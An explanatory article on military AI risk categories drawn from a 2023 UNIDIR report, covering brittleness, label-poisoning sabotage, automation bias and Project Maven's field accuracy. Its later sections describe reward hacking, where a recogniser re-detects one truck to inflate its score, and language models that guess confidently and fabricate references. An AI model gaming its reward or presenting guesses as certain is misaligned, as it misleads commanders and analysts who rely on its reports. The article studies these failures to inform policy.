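# Safety, Security and Human–Machine Interaction Risks in Military AI

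## The three categories and the report that set them out

Military AI is artificial intelligence (AI) used by armed forces, both in weapons and for many other purposes. *AI and International Security*, an October 2023 report by Ioana Puscas, divides the risks of military AI into three categories. Safety risks come from a system's own limits and flaws, without anyone intending the failure, as when software misreads a scene unlike anything in its training. Security risks come from people who deliberately corrupt, deceive, copy or disable a system. Human–machine interaction risks come from how people use or supervise a system, as when an officer believes a wrong output, and they can arise even when the system works exactly as designed. Puscas wrote the report at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous, voluntarily funded policy institute in Geneva.

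### What military AI covers

Governments have argued about autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes these as weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. From 2023 the debate also covered the use of AI in targeting, planning and intelligence analysis. According to SIPRI, reports from Gaza and Ukraine in 2025 drew policymakers' attention to decision-support systems, which is software that gives a person information or recommendations but leaves the decision to them.

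Many military uses of AI involve no weapon. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace and Security*, a UNIDIR policy note by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025), describes software that helps commanders analyse targets and compare plans, and software that searches satellite images and communications traffic for signs of a threat. Navigation systems can keep an uncrewed aircraft working after it loses contact with its operator. AI also predicts when engines will need servicing, routes supply convoys and simulates the enemy in training. Persi Paoli and colleagues count even finance and procurement tools as military AI when an army runs them, and point out that an adversary has reason to attack those too.

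The word "AI" covers many kinds of system. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) objects that writers on military affairs often use it for one particular system, or so loosely that readers cannot tell which system they mean, and offers a rough list of types instead. The complaint is fair, because a program that recognises tanks in aerial photographs and one that summarises intelligence reports share only some weaknesses.

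Most of these systems do use machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples, called training data, instead of following rules written by a programmer. Suppose a navy wants software that spots ships. Engineers gather thousands of photographs, label each one "ship" or "no ship", and feed them to a model, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. After each round of answers, the training procedure adjusts those values slightly to bring the next answers closer to the labels. Once trained, the model can take in a new photograph and output a label, often with a confidence score. In another system the output might be a route, a list of suggested targets or a written summary. The model learns only from the labelled photographs, without being given a definition of a ship. Puscas, who uses the same example, notes that a change in the weather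 may be enough to make the model miss a ship.

### A vocabulary for diplomats

The 2023 report is the first half of a UNIDIR project on confidence-building measures, which are steps states take to reduce mistrust and the risk of accidental conflict, such as exchanging information. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), a framing paper, had set out the plan, which was to map the risks first and then explore with states and others what could be done about them. In the project's final report, published in July 2024 under the same main title, Puscas cites Cold War precedents. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1963 to set up a direct line between their leaders, and in 1972 they signed an agreement that included notice of naval exercises. At Helsinki in 1975, 35 states accepted voluntary measures for informing one another about major military activities and observing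 them.

None of these measures removed the causes of the conflict, but they required the parties to have some idea which accidents they feared. Puscas thought that idea was missing for AI. The framing paper describes technical communities that each study the failures in their own field, with nobody connecting the results for policymakers. The 2023 report was meant to connect these results and provide a shared lexicon. Puscas based it on published research and seven interviews with experts. It contains no new experiments, and its categories organise what specialists already knew. Because it doesn't count accidents, it doesn't show how often each kind of failure happens.

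Puscas draws on two standards bodies to define "risk". The International Organization for Standardization's ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a more concrete definition, which combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. In a hypothetical example, if a drone's navigation fails on one flight in a thousand and an air force makes 500 flights a year along a border, it should expect one failure every two years on average. In quiet times, a failure may result in a lost drone and an apology. In a crisis, a failure is no more probable, but its consequences may be far worse, so the risk is greater.

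Puscas considers only consequences between states: accidents and escalation in armed conflict, effects that governments struggle to contain, and worsening relations. The report does not quantify either part of the NIST formula, and Puscas deliberately leaves priorities to the states that would negotiate the measures.

### Two clusters, and a drone that crosses a border

The three categories make up what Puscas calls the risks of AI technology, the first of two clusters. Puscas attributes safety risks to inherent limitations in how people develop AI systems and how the systems work. The two main examples are brittleness, where a system performs well within a narrow range of conditions but fails suddenly outside it, and problems in specifying what a system is supposed to do. Puscas adds that careless handling of data can also cause a malfunction.

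Puscas mostly calls security risks "cybersecurity risks" and defines them as malicious, intentional attacks that can disrupt how a system learns and acts. The report uses three types of attack long established in computer security. An attack on confidentiality extracts hidden information about the model or its data. An attack on integrity makes the system give wrong answers, typically by altering data, and an attack on availability slows or stops the system.

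Human–machine interaction risks are defined more loosely than the other two categories, by the setting in which they arise rather than by their cause. They include any risk that arises when people work with AI systems and use them inadequately. The main examples are automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system even against contrary evidence, and poor trust calibration, a mismatch between a person's trust and what the system can do. Puscas calls the result "misuse", a word that also appears in the report for the hostile use of AI to make weapons. "Malicious use" is a clearer term for that second meaning.

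The second cluster, the risks of AI to global security, also has three parts. Miscalculation means acting on a wrong reading of an adversary or a situation, for example because a forecasting tool misrepresented it. Escalation is an increase in the scope or intensity of a confrontation between states. It may be deliberate, accidental or inadvertent, as when one side crosses a threshold that it thought harmless but the other did not. Proliferation covers the spread of weapons with AI's help, including weapons of mass destruction, and the spread of AI software itself, which is easy to copy and adapt.

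A short scenario in the report shows how a fault in the first cluster can cause a problem in the second. A state sends a surveillance drone to watch movements along a contested border. To guard against the security risk that an enemy might jam or fake the satellite signal, the drone also navigates by camera, using an algorithm trained on real footage and simulated flights. Near the border, over terrain cluttered with mountains, lakes and settlements, the vision system fails and the drone flies into the neighbour's airspace at a time of high tension. This is a safety failure because nobody attacked the drone or ordered it across the border. The neighbour can see only the intrusion, however, and Puscas suggests that it could mistake this for a provocation or an attack and immediately respond with force.

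This scenario shows why the project aimed at confidence-building measures. Besides using a better algorithm to make the crossing less likely, the two sides could make it less dangerous with a telephone line between their headquarters. The scenario doesn't show how likely a stray drone is to lead to an armed response. Puscas concedes that accidental wars have been relatively rare because leaders under great tension have usually looked for a way out, and the worst cases remain partly speculation, according to the report's conclusion. The worry is that automated systems responding at speed would give leaders less time to find a way out.

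### Where the categories came from

Puscas presents the line between safety and security as the usual way of dividing the technology's risks. One of the report's main sources for it is *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), by Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard. They counted more than 200 papers in two years just on attacks against machine-learning systems, too many for practitioners to follow, let alone lawyers and policymakers. They also noticed that developers and lawyers faced with a machine-learning failure tended to picture a familiar software attack, such as data theft. So they drew up a single list of failures for all these groups and tried it out with teams across Microsoft, 23 outside partners and governments.

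The list separates intentional from unintentional failures. In the eleven intentional failures, an active adversary tries to make the system misclassify something, to infer private training data or to steal the algorithm. In the six unintentional failures, the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome" without any attacker. That wording fits a system that follows its instructions to the letter but defeats their purpose better than it fits a model that simply makes an error. Puscas's definition of safety risks, which refers to systems performing incorrectly, covers such errors more easily. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which offers guidance for practitioners, had already adopted the division, citing Siva Kumar and colleagues for the catalogue of attacks.

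Puscas reprints five of the six unintentional failures in a table of safety problems. The missing one is incomplete testing, the failure to try a system in the realistic conditions it would have to work in. The 2023 report discusses testing at length in its chapter on human–machine interaction, because it treats tests as the way people come to trust a system. The 2021 guidance lists inadequate testing among the sources of unintentional failure. Both placements make sense, which suggests that the scheme leaves its user some choice in how to classify a problem.

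Unlike the first two, the third category comes from human-factors research, an older field that studies how people work with machines. Siva Kumar and colleagues classify failures of the machine-learning system, so neither half of their list covers an operator who approves a bad recommendation. Puscas traces the study of such operators to the 1970s and cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in industrial plants in 1983. Bainbridge argued that as automation becomes more advanced, more depends on the human who must take over when it fails, and that person needs more skill. Research on self-driving cars has since added to this work. Puscas took the layout of the whole taxonomy from a classification of security risks for commercial space missions.

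### The scheme since 2023

Puscas writes in the introduction that drawing boundaries between the categories is "not always clear-cut", because AI is a general-purpose technology used in both planning software and moving vehicles, and because some systems continue to adapt in use. One risk can also worsen another. For example, an operator's automation bias can keep a system's poor performance from being noticed, which involves both safety and human–machine interaction. Puscas adds in *AI Risks Taxonomy*, a short version of the report, that an attacker can exploit a safety failure to compromise the system further.

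UNIDIR used the scheme as intended in the project's second phase, when Puscas based consultations with states about possible measures on it, through a workshop and a survey. The 2024 report also widened the scope from military applications, the subject of the 2022 framing paper, to AI in international peace and security generally, expressly including non-military uses.

The institute has since changed its three headings. Its 2025 policy note, by Persi Paoli and colleagues including Puscas, divides the challenges of military AI into technological, security, and legal, policy and ethical ones. "Security" covers different risks here than in the 2023 report. It now means the security of states and includes miscalculation, escalation, arms races and proliferation, which made up most of Puscas's second cluster. Attacks on AI systems fall under technology, and human–machine interaction has no heading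 of its own.

UNODA's *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025*, from the UN's disarmament office, keeps human–machine interaction as a separate category but combines safety and security, treating unreliability and attacks together as technical concerns. It also adds malicious use. Governments seem more concerned with the consequences between states. Afina (2026), in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, summarises five regional consultations that UNIDIR facilitated in 2025. Participants repeatedly raised concerns including armed groups acquiring AI-enabled capabilities, escalation involving nuclear-armed states, and supply chain security.

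## What puts a risk in one category rather than another

The 2023 report defines three kinds of risk but gives no procedure for sorting actual accidents. One way to sort them is to ask whether an adversary acted to cause the failure, whether the system performed within its stated limits, and whether the operator's reliance on the system matched what it could do. The operator is anyone who uses or supervises the system or approves its output.

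### One bus, three causes

All three questions apply to a scenario Puscas describes, in which an armed drone searches for a column of military vehicles. Its software classifies the vehicles in view and sends alerts to a remote command post, where operators approve or reject each strike. In one alert the software labels a civilian bus a military truck, the operators approve the strike, and the drone hits the bus. Puscas attributes the error to sabotage, but snow or a careless operator could produce the same result.

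Suppose snow caused the error. The engineers trained the model on summer photographs of buses with visible windows and bright paint, both of which snow now hides. Nobody has interfered with the software, and the manufacturer promised that it would work in winter. The alert carries a high confidence score, which the operators have good reason to believe after months of accurate alerts. Only the system has failed to perform as it should, so this is a safety risk. The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), a risk guideline published by the European Defence Agency, lists this kind of mismatch between test data and real weather. It also warns that a system may attach high confidence to wrong predictions.

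In Puscas's own version, a third party gains access to the model and subtly changes which vehicles in its dataset are labelled "enemy", so the model now treats buses as targets. The score is high again, the operation is moving fast, and the operators approve. This is a security risk, even though the software also produced a wrong result. Classification has to start with whether an adversary was involved, because otherwise every successful attack on a model would also count as a safety failure.

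Now suppose the weather is clear and nobody has touched the data. The software flags the bus with a confidence score of 0.55. If the manufacturer has calibrated the scores well, about 55 of every 100 alerts with that score are right and 45 are wrong. The army knew to expect such errors, so the system has performed within its limits. Standing orders require the operator to check the video before approving any alert below 0.9, and the risk is one of human–machine interaction because the operator approved this one without reading it.

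The passengers suffer the same harm in each case, and alerts caused by snow and sabotage would look identical on the operator's screen. Risks are categorized by cause, so investigators can't assign a category until they have examined the weather and test reports, the access log for the training data, and the record of what the operator opened before approving.

Even then, whether a system was used within its limits depends on what limits somebody wrote down. If the manual restricts the software to clear weather and a commander uses it in snow, the fault lies with the people who used it, and the accident moves from the safety category to human–machine interaction. If nobody stated any limits, nobody can answer the question. Puscas argues that users must learn where and how a system is brittle. Without that knowledge, an army can't tell whether a system failed or should never have been used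 in those conditions.

### Two dividing principles and four cells

Puscas sorts risks by two criteria. Intent separates safety risks from security risks, and whether the failure occurs in the machine or in the person separates both from human–machine interaction risks. Two criteria with two values each allow four categories, but Puscas names only three.

| | Nobody intended the failure | Someone intended the failure |
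|---|---|---|
| **The machine fails** | Safety risk: snow makes the software label a bus as a truck | Security risk: an intruder alters the training labels |
| **The person fails** | Human–machine interaction risk: the operator approves a low-confidence alert unread | No name: an adversary deliberately misleads the operator |

An attacker could reach the unnamed cell by forging a message from headquarters to the drone's operator: "Column confirmed hostile, approve all alerts." The drone's software would still produce doubtful alerts and score them accurately, but the operator would approve them. Because the attack leaves the system itself untouched, it falls outside Puscas's security risks. The looser definition of human–machine interaction risks could include it, but the main examples of those risks involve no attacker.

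*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database of AI risks compiled from published classifications, puts malicious actors' exploitation of users' trust under "Overreliance and unsafe use", alongside innocent over-reliance. This grouping gives more weight to where the failure occurs than to intent. A counter-intelligence officer would probably give more weight to intent, because they have to find the attacker.

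By March 2025 the database held 1,612 risks from 65 classifications. Slattery and colleagues coded each by who or what caused it, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The sources presented 34 per cent of the risks as intentional and 35 per cent as unintentional, and left the intent unclear for the other 31 per cent. These figures count descriptions in documents, so they don't measure how common attacks are, but they suggest that the intent test is harder to apply than it looks. The coding by cause differs from the rows of the grid because its "human" group includes attackers as well as careless users.

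The TAID Working Group sorts risks by intent alone. Its guideline traces safety risks to functional failures of the system, human error or bad design, so the unread alert and the snow are both safety risks, and the group needs no separate category for human–machine interaction.

Intent must mean wanting the failure, not just acting deliberately. The operator who approved the alert pressed the button on purpose, and a factory worker may deliberately bypass a safety switch to save time, but neither wants an accident. BSI's *Safety of machinery*, a standards document on security for machine control systems, concentrates on "intentional malicious actions" and leaves out foreseeable misuse such as a physical bypass. By the same reasoning, a soldier who silences an irritating alarm creates a human–machine interaction risk, while a saboteur who silences it to let an attack through creates a security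 risk.

### How safety and security engineers define their fields

Two failures that look alike may need different defences if an adversary causes only one of them. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates this with a message sent over a noisy line. Alice sends Bob a message *m* with a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number that anyone can compute from the message using a public formula. Bob receives *m′* and checks whether CRC(*m′*) equals *S*. If noise has corrupted the message, the two checksums will almost always differ.

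The checksum is useless against Eve, who intercepts the message and rewrites it. She knows the formula, so she computes a new checksum for the false message and Bob's test passes. Alice instead needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which also depends on a key *k* that only she and Bob have.

Software may mistake a bus for a target because of snow or because an intruder changed its training labels, and the two causes need different repairs. Engineers can reduce the errors caused by snow by adding snowy photographs to the training data and testing the software on other snowy photographs. This works because the weather doesn't react to the repair, whereas an intruder does. Someone who can change the training labels may be able to change the test labels to match, and the software would then pass its test while still confusing buses with targets. To guard against an intruder,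 engineers need access controls and a trustworthy copy of the data.

The two professions also measure success differently. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026), a paper on AI companies' safety frameworks, compares the standard definitions of safety and security. The international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable under society's current values. Computer security usually starts from a policy that divides a system's states into authorised and unauthorised ones, and any entry into an unauthorised state is a breach.

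A breach therefore doesn't require any harm. If engineers discover the altered labels and restore them before the drone flies, a breach has still occurred. If the drone hits the bus because of snow, that is an accident but not a breach. Singhal adds that safety work can stop when the remaining risk is tolerable, although engineers must reassess it as conditions change. Security work against an adversary who adapts has no natural stopping point, so the system's owner has to choose one. Singhal draws these contrasts for analysis and accepts that the disciplines overlap.

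The Guide 51 definition fits weapons awkwardly because weapons are meant to cause harm. For an armed drone, the risk to reduce is harm to people who are not lawful targets. Puscas's report also includes harm to relations between states.

*The Coupling of Safety and Security* (Bieder and Pettersen Gould, 2020), a collection on hazardous industries, describes another common distinction, based on the direction of the harm rather than intent. Safety means that a system doesn't harm its surroundings, and security means that the surroundings don't harm the system. By this test, all three versions of the bus strike are safety failures, because each time the drone kills people outside it. The sabotaged version is also a security failure, because an outsider first damaged the model. The intent test would classify that version only as a security failure.

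Industries also differ in how they use the words "safety" and "security". *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared their use in power grids, nuclear plants and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. The IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), a joint report on safety and security in industrial control, has a separate clause on common terms with different definitions.

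Translation is another problem for a vocabulary intended for diplomats. Spiekermann points out that German, Spanish, Portuguese and Swedish often use a single word for safety and security. In Spanish, an official language of the United Nations, that word is *seguridad*, so a delegate needs an extra phrase, such as "against accidents" or "against attacks", to distinguish two of the report's three categories.

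The engineer Nancy Leveson rejects the separation in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Leveson, 2020). She argues that people can define the words however they like, so they should choose the definition that best helps to prevent harm, and she prefers one that covers both. Her slides for *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* define safety as the absence of losses, whether inadvertent or intentional. There is a good practical case for this broad definition. Having a second person watch the video before every strike might save the bus whether the cause was snow, sabotage or a careless colleague. An engineer who started from the loss would look for such a check early, whereas three separate teams might each miss it.

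Whether someone caused a failure deliberately still matters after the event, especially between governments. More data can fix an error caused by snow, but fixing one caused by sabotage starts with finding the saboteur. Puscas warns that the possible involvement of a third party could aggravate tensions in unpredictable ways and make it harder to end hostilities. A government that has hit a neighbour's bus would have to explain whether its software failed or someone corrupted it, and the neighbour might not believe either explanation.

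### Hazard, threat and vulnerability

Writers on AI often use "hazard", "threat" and "vulnerability" interchangeably. A hazard is a potential source of harm and needs no adversary. Software that confuses snow-covered buses with trucks is a hazard once it guides an armed drone, even if no snow has fallen yet. In security work, a threat is a possible attack or the adversary who might carry it out, such as a hostile intelligence service planning to alter the drone's data. A vulnerability is a weakness that an adversary can exploit, such as a label file that any contractor can edit. Lin and colleagues locate such weaknesses in a system's design, implementation, data handling or surroundings.

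They add a fourth term, the asset, which is the thing of value that the adversary is after. It may be the model, the data or the task that the system performs. A hostile service that can't get at the file is still a threat but can't carry out this attack. An unprotected file does no damage until someone exploits it, whereas snow can cause harm without an adversary.

Despite these differences, the two vocabularies have a similar structure. Schnieder, Schnieder and Stander (2017), in *Railway Safety and Security*, wrote out the standard terms of both fields in a formal notation and found two chains of causation with the same structure. This helps to explain why engineers can often analyse accidents and attacks with similar diagrams, even when the defences differ.

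The same flaw can also be part of both chains. If a model recognises a bus mainly by its windows, snow may cover them by chance, which is a hazard. An enemy who learns about the weakness can cover them on purpose, which makes the flaw a vulnerability. Fixing a safety problem therefore sometimes removes an opportunity for attack.

Puscas gives a second version of the bus scenario, in which the attacker can't get into the software and paints military insignia on civilian buses instead. The system mistakes the buses for military targets and misses the real ones, which are disguised with other markings. This time the operators realise what has happened, reject the strike and switch off the recognition software, but they then need more time to find the real column. The buses survive, but the attacker has deprived the operators of a tool. Whether they were right to switch it off depends on how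 well they can do the job without it.

### What "misuse" means

In *Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley define use as operators voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or under-using it. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on human performance.

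An operator who approves an alert without reading it is misusing the software, while ignoring an accurate alert is disuse. Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse mainly to false alarms, which designers often cause by forgetting how rarely the software will encounter what it is meant to detect. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass a camera and ten of them are military trucks. Software that detects nine of the trucks and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of the other 990 vehicles produces nine correct alerts and about 50 false ones. An operator who sees more than five false alerts for each correct one has some reason to stop checking them.

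These terms apply to real cases. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) mentions the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. It also mentions paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers, undermining their potential benefits. When machine and person both fail in the same accident, as on the ship, the questions about limits and reliance each reveal a fault.

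An investigator needs a standard to judge whether someone relied too much on a system. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, bases its standard on rational choice. It defines misuse as relying on an aid when ignoring it would bring greater gains or smaller losses, and disuse as the reverse. Judging reliance therefore depends on the consequences of errors as well as the system's accuracy. If software identifies trucks correctly 80 per cent of the time and a tired operator manages 70 per cent, relying on the software may be rational despite its errors. It may be irrational if the software's mistakes lead to strikes on buses and the operator's lead to missed trucks.

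Dzindolet and colleagues also measured misuse and disuse. Participants saw about 200 pictures of terrain for three-quarters of a second each, half of them containing a soldier in varying degrees of camouflage. A computer aid told them whether a soldier was present before they gave their own answer. The researchers defined misuse as the share of answers that were wrong when the aid was wrong, and disuse as the share that were wrong when the aid was right. Misuse was more common, at 27 per cent compared with 13 per cent for disuse. The measure is imperfect because it counts someone who follows a wrong aid the same as someone who would have missed the soldier anyway.

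In related experiments, people recorded their own answers before the aid gave its verdict, then chose whether their answers or the aid's would determine their reward. Even among those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate, 81 per cent chose their own. A person can evidently lean towards misuse in one arrangement and disuse in another, so it is risky to explain an accident by the operator's character.

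Abuse concerns the people who designed the job rather than the operator. If a commander gives one operator hundreds of alerts an hour, the operator can be expected to approve some without reading them. Parasuraman and Riley say that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. An investigator who checks only whether the operator's reliance matched the system's ability would find the immediate mistake but miss the commander's decision that made it likely.

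Puscas uses "misuse" more broadly, for many kinds of inadequate use, including under-reliance and poor training, which would be disuse or abuse in the 1997 terms. Lin and colleagues place misuse in both of their categories, since it can be a user's reliance on wrong medical advice from a chatbot or an attacker's manipulation of a chatbot into writing malicious code. Slattery and colleagues group "misuse" with malicious actors and list over-reliance separately. A promise to "prevent misuse" could therefore refer to training soldiers or to keeping software away from criminals.

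Malicious use fits none of the grid's four cells because it can occur without a machine failing or anyone misjudging its abilities. For example, an armed group might use perfectly working recognition software to find buses to attack. Puscas covers the spread of such tools under proliferation.

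## Safety risks, the failures nobody intended

An AI system can fail even when nobody attacks it or operates it carelessly. It may, for example, mistake a snow-covered bus for a truck. Puscas traces such failures mainly to brittleness, a system's sudden failure outside the conditions it handles well, and to specification problems, where the task engineers gave the system differs from the one they had in mind. Engineers already knew both problems from software that recognises objects or steers vehicles. Since 2023 armed forces have also tried out language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models can invent facts and give different advice on the same question.

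### How a good test score can mislead

Suppose engineers build a program that labels objects in images, and it is right on 98 per cent of clear images and 60 per cent of snowy ones. They test it on 1,000 images, of which 50 show snow. It labels 931 of the 950 clear images and 30 of the 50 snowy ones correctly, an overall accuracy of 96.1 per cent. The army then sends it to a northern front in winter, where 700 of every 1,000 images show snow. There it labels 294 of the 300 clear images and 420 of the 700 snowy ones correctly, so its overall accuracy falls to 71.4 per cent.

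The model is unchanged and recognises each kind of image as well as before. Its overall accuracy falls because this figure is an average weighted by the mix of images, which has changed. If *s* is the share of snowy images, accuracy is 98 − 38*s* per cent, so it falls by 3.8 percentage points for every ten-point rise in that share. Errors per thousand images rise from 39 to 286, more than sevenfold.

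If the engineers took their training images from the same collection as the test images, this is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. The training helps explain why snow causes so many errors. Each training step adjusts the model to reduce its errors on the training images. When only one in twenty of those images shows snow, getting the snowy ones right reduces the total error only slightly, so the model comes to depend on features that work in clear weather, such as the outline of a window.

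In this example the engineers could have predicted the winter drop in accuracy from a weather forecast, because they had a separate accuracy figure for snow. They could not have predicted a drop caused by smoke if none of their test images contained any. Puscas stresses that a brittle model isn't necessarily weak. It may perform very well inside its bounds, which makes it easy to trust even when it is about to leave them.

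More varied training data helps, but engineers can undo some of the benefit when they tune the system. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon trained on many kinds of landscape but tested only in temperate Europe. If its makers keep whichever adjustments improve its results there, they gradually fit it to Europe. It may then do badly in the tropics despite having trained on tropical images, and its makers won't know because they haven't tested it there.

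### Recognisers that met a new view

The US Air Force ran into this problem with an experimental target recogniser, which Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence official, described in December 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well under perfect conditions, when the sensor viewed the ground at a slant and there was only one surface-to-surface missile to find. The testers then gave it several missiles to find, using data from another sensor that viewed the ground from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that the program was now right about 25 per cent of the time, while its own estimate was 90 per cent.

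Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. He didn't say how many images the test used, and because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, the result can't show which change caused the drop in performance. It does show how far performance can fall when the view of an object changes.

The obvious remedy is to collect more images, as driverless-car companies do, but this is harder for armies. According to Defense One, they may have plenty of overhead drone and satellite imagery but very little from other viewpoints, and it is harder to photograph a Russian or Chinese missile from several angles than a pedestrian. Researchers increasingly fill the gaps with synthetic images generated from real ones.

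Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by searching drone video for objects, encountered shifts of this kind in several countries. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the programme, reports that more than half of its early detections in Somalia were wrong. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines because people there walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

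In Ukraine, Maven had difficulty with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. According to Bloomberg figures repeated by Nordot, soldiers correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, falling to 30 per cent in snow. Without a figure for soldiers in snow, we can't tell how much of that drop was due to the software and how much to snow making tanks harder for anyone to see.

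The Americans fixed some of this quickly. In Bateman and Manson's podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Manson says that in the first weeks of the invasion US forces gathered more satellite images, including examples from the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and pressed technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight. The published percentages are therefore a poor guide to Maven today. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the platform built around these algorithms has improved dramatically since 2024, but gives no new accuracy figures for recognition.

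### Why a wrong answer can come with high confidence

The gap between 25 and 90 per cent in the Air Force test seems odd if a confidence score measures how much the software knows. It usually measures something narrower. A typical recogniser gives every label it has learned a raw score, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent. With only two labels, "truck" and "bus", and raw scores *t* and *b*, the usual formula is:

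confidence in "truck" = eᵗ / (eᵗ + eᵇ)

Scores of 4 for "truck" and 1 for "bus" give 95 per cent confidence that the object is a truck. Scores of −3 and −6 give the same result, because only the difference between the scores matters. The second pair might come from a snow-covered hut that looks little like either vehicle. The software has no label for a hut, so it divides the whole 100 per cent between "truck" and "bus". The confidence figure therefore leaves out the evidence that neither label fits, which is that both scores are low.

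Training tends to push the scores further apart. The usual method rates a model higher for assigning the correct label 99 per cent than for assigning it 90, so training keeps raising the model's confidence even after the model has stopped making mistakes on the training images.

Engineers can calibrate the scores by comparing them with results on test images and adjusting them to match. The calibration holds for images like those in the test, but a new sensor angle can make both the software and its scores less accurate. The scores are therefore least reliable when an operator most needs a warning. An order to check the video for every alert scored below 0.9, as in the bus example, would let through any error scored at 0.9 or above.

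### Specification and reward hacking

More training data won't help if the engineers have set the wrong task. Engineers train a learning system to optimize an objective, a formula that scores its outputs and can include only what a computer can measure. Puscas distinguishes the "design specification", which engineers build into the system, from the "revealed specification", which is what the system does in use. Both may differ from what the engineers wanted.

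A system can score well on its objective without learning what its designers intended if it relies on a spurious correlation, an association between two things that have no causal connection. Puscas imagines an uncrewed ground vehicle on a quiet surveillance task that often encounters trees beside warehouses, and whose navigation software learns to rely on the pairing. Using the trees improves the software's score as long as the pairing lasts, and the objective doesn't mark them as irrelevant. The fault appears when the vehicle reaches a warehouse with no trees nearby. An accident investigator could also reasonably call this failure brittleness.

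Reward hacking occurs when a system finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose of the score. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually shifts towards those that earn the most. In Puscas's example, a target recognition system rewarded for detecting military trucks in an area learns to circle a small part of that area and detect the same truck repeatedly.

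Suppose each detection earns one point and a full search of the area finds eight trucks in an hour. The system would earn eight points for the search, but 60 for detecting the same truck once a minute. All 60 detections would be correct, so checking the accuracy of the labels wouldn't reveal a problem, but a commander who read the total as a count of vehicles would believe that a large force had gathered. The engineers could give points only for trucks that the system hasn't seen before. The system would then need a way to tell trucks apart, and it might earn extra points by treating the same truck as a new one when seen from behind.

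Puscas adapted the example from a well-known story about a cleaning robot that was rewarded for collecting dust and learned to dump it and collect it again. Neither describes an actual military accident. Puscas acknowledges that engineers find and fix many such faults during training, but it would be unwise to rely on them to catch every fault as tasks become more complex. A reward can also fail to account for harm to the surroundings. A program rewarded only for fast deliveries could send supply trucks down the one road that villagers use to reach a hospital.

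### Language models that guess

Language models have the same two problems when they work with text. A model first learns to predict what comes next in vast amounts of text, and its developers then train it further on tests and on people's ratings of its answers. According to CSIS, language models in the Maven Smart System let analysts ask questions in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and develop possible courses of action. The models influence how people interpret the targets in the images, although they don't detect those targets.

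The best-known fault of language models is hallucination, a plausible statement that is false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains it as an ordinary classification error. If nothing in the training text allows a model to distinguish a true statement from a false one, it will sometimes produce the false one. A model can learn spelling from many regular examples, but the load limit of a particular bridge follows no such pattern, and if the text hardly mentions it, a wrong number looks as plausible as the right one.

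Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess when they don't know an answer because of how tests are scored. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20 per cent chance of being right would average 0.2 points by guessing and none by admitting ignorance, so it should always guess. If each wrong answer lost a point, guessing would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and admitting ignorance would be better. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. It adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, which trains models to sound certain. As with the truck-counting system, the models learned what developers rewarded, in this case scoring well on tests.

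The wording of an answer is therefore a weak guide to its truth. *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) found that 75.3 per cent of the models' wrong answers expressed no doubt. Answers that expressed doubt were wrong 64 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the wording scored 0.56 for separating right answers from wrong ones. The study also included questions that left out what they referred to. When the models answered these without asking for clarification, they mentioned the gap or stated an assumption only 5.7 per cent of the time. An officer who asks about "the bridge" in a sector with two bridges could get a fluent answer about the wrong one.

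Fabricated sources are a particular danger in intelligence work, where readers judge a report partly by where its information came from. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) found that language models fabricated between 11.4 and 56.8 per cent of references in academic writing, depending on the model, the subject and the wording of the request.

### What tests on military tasks have measured

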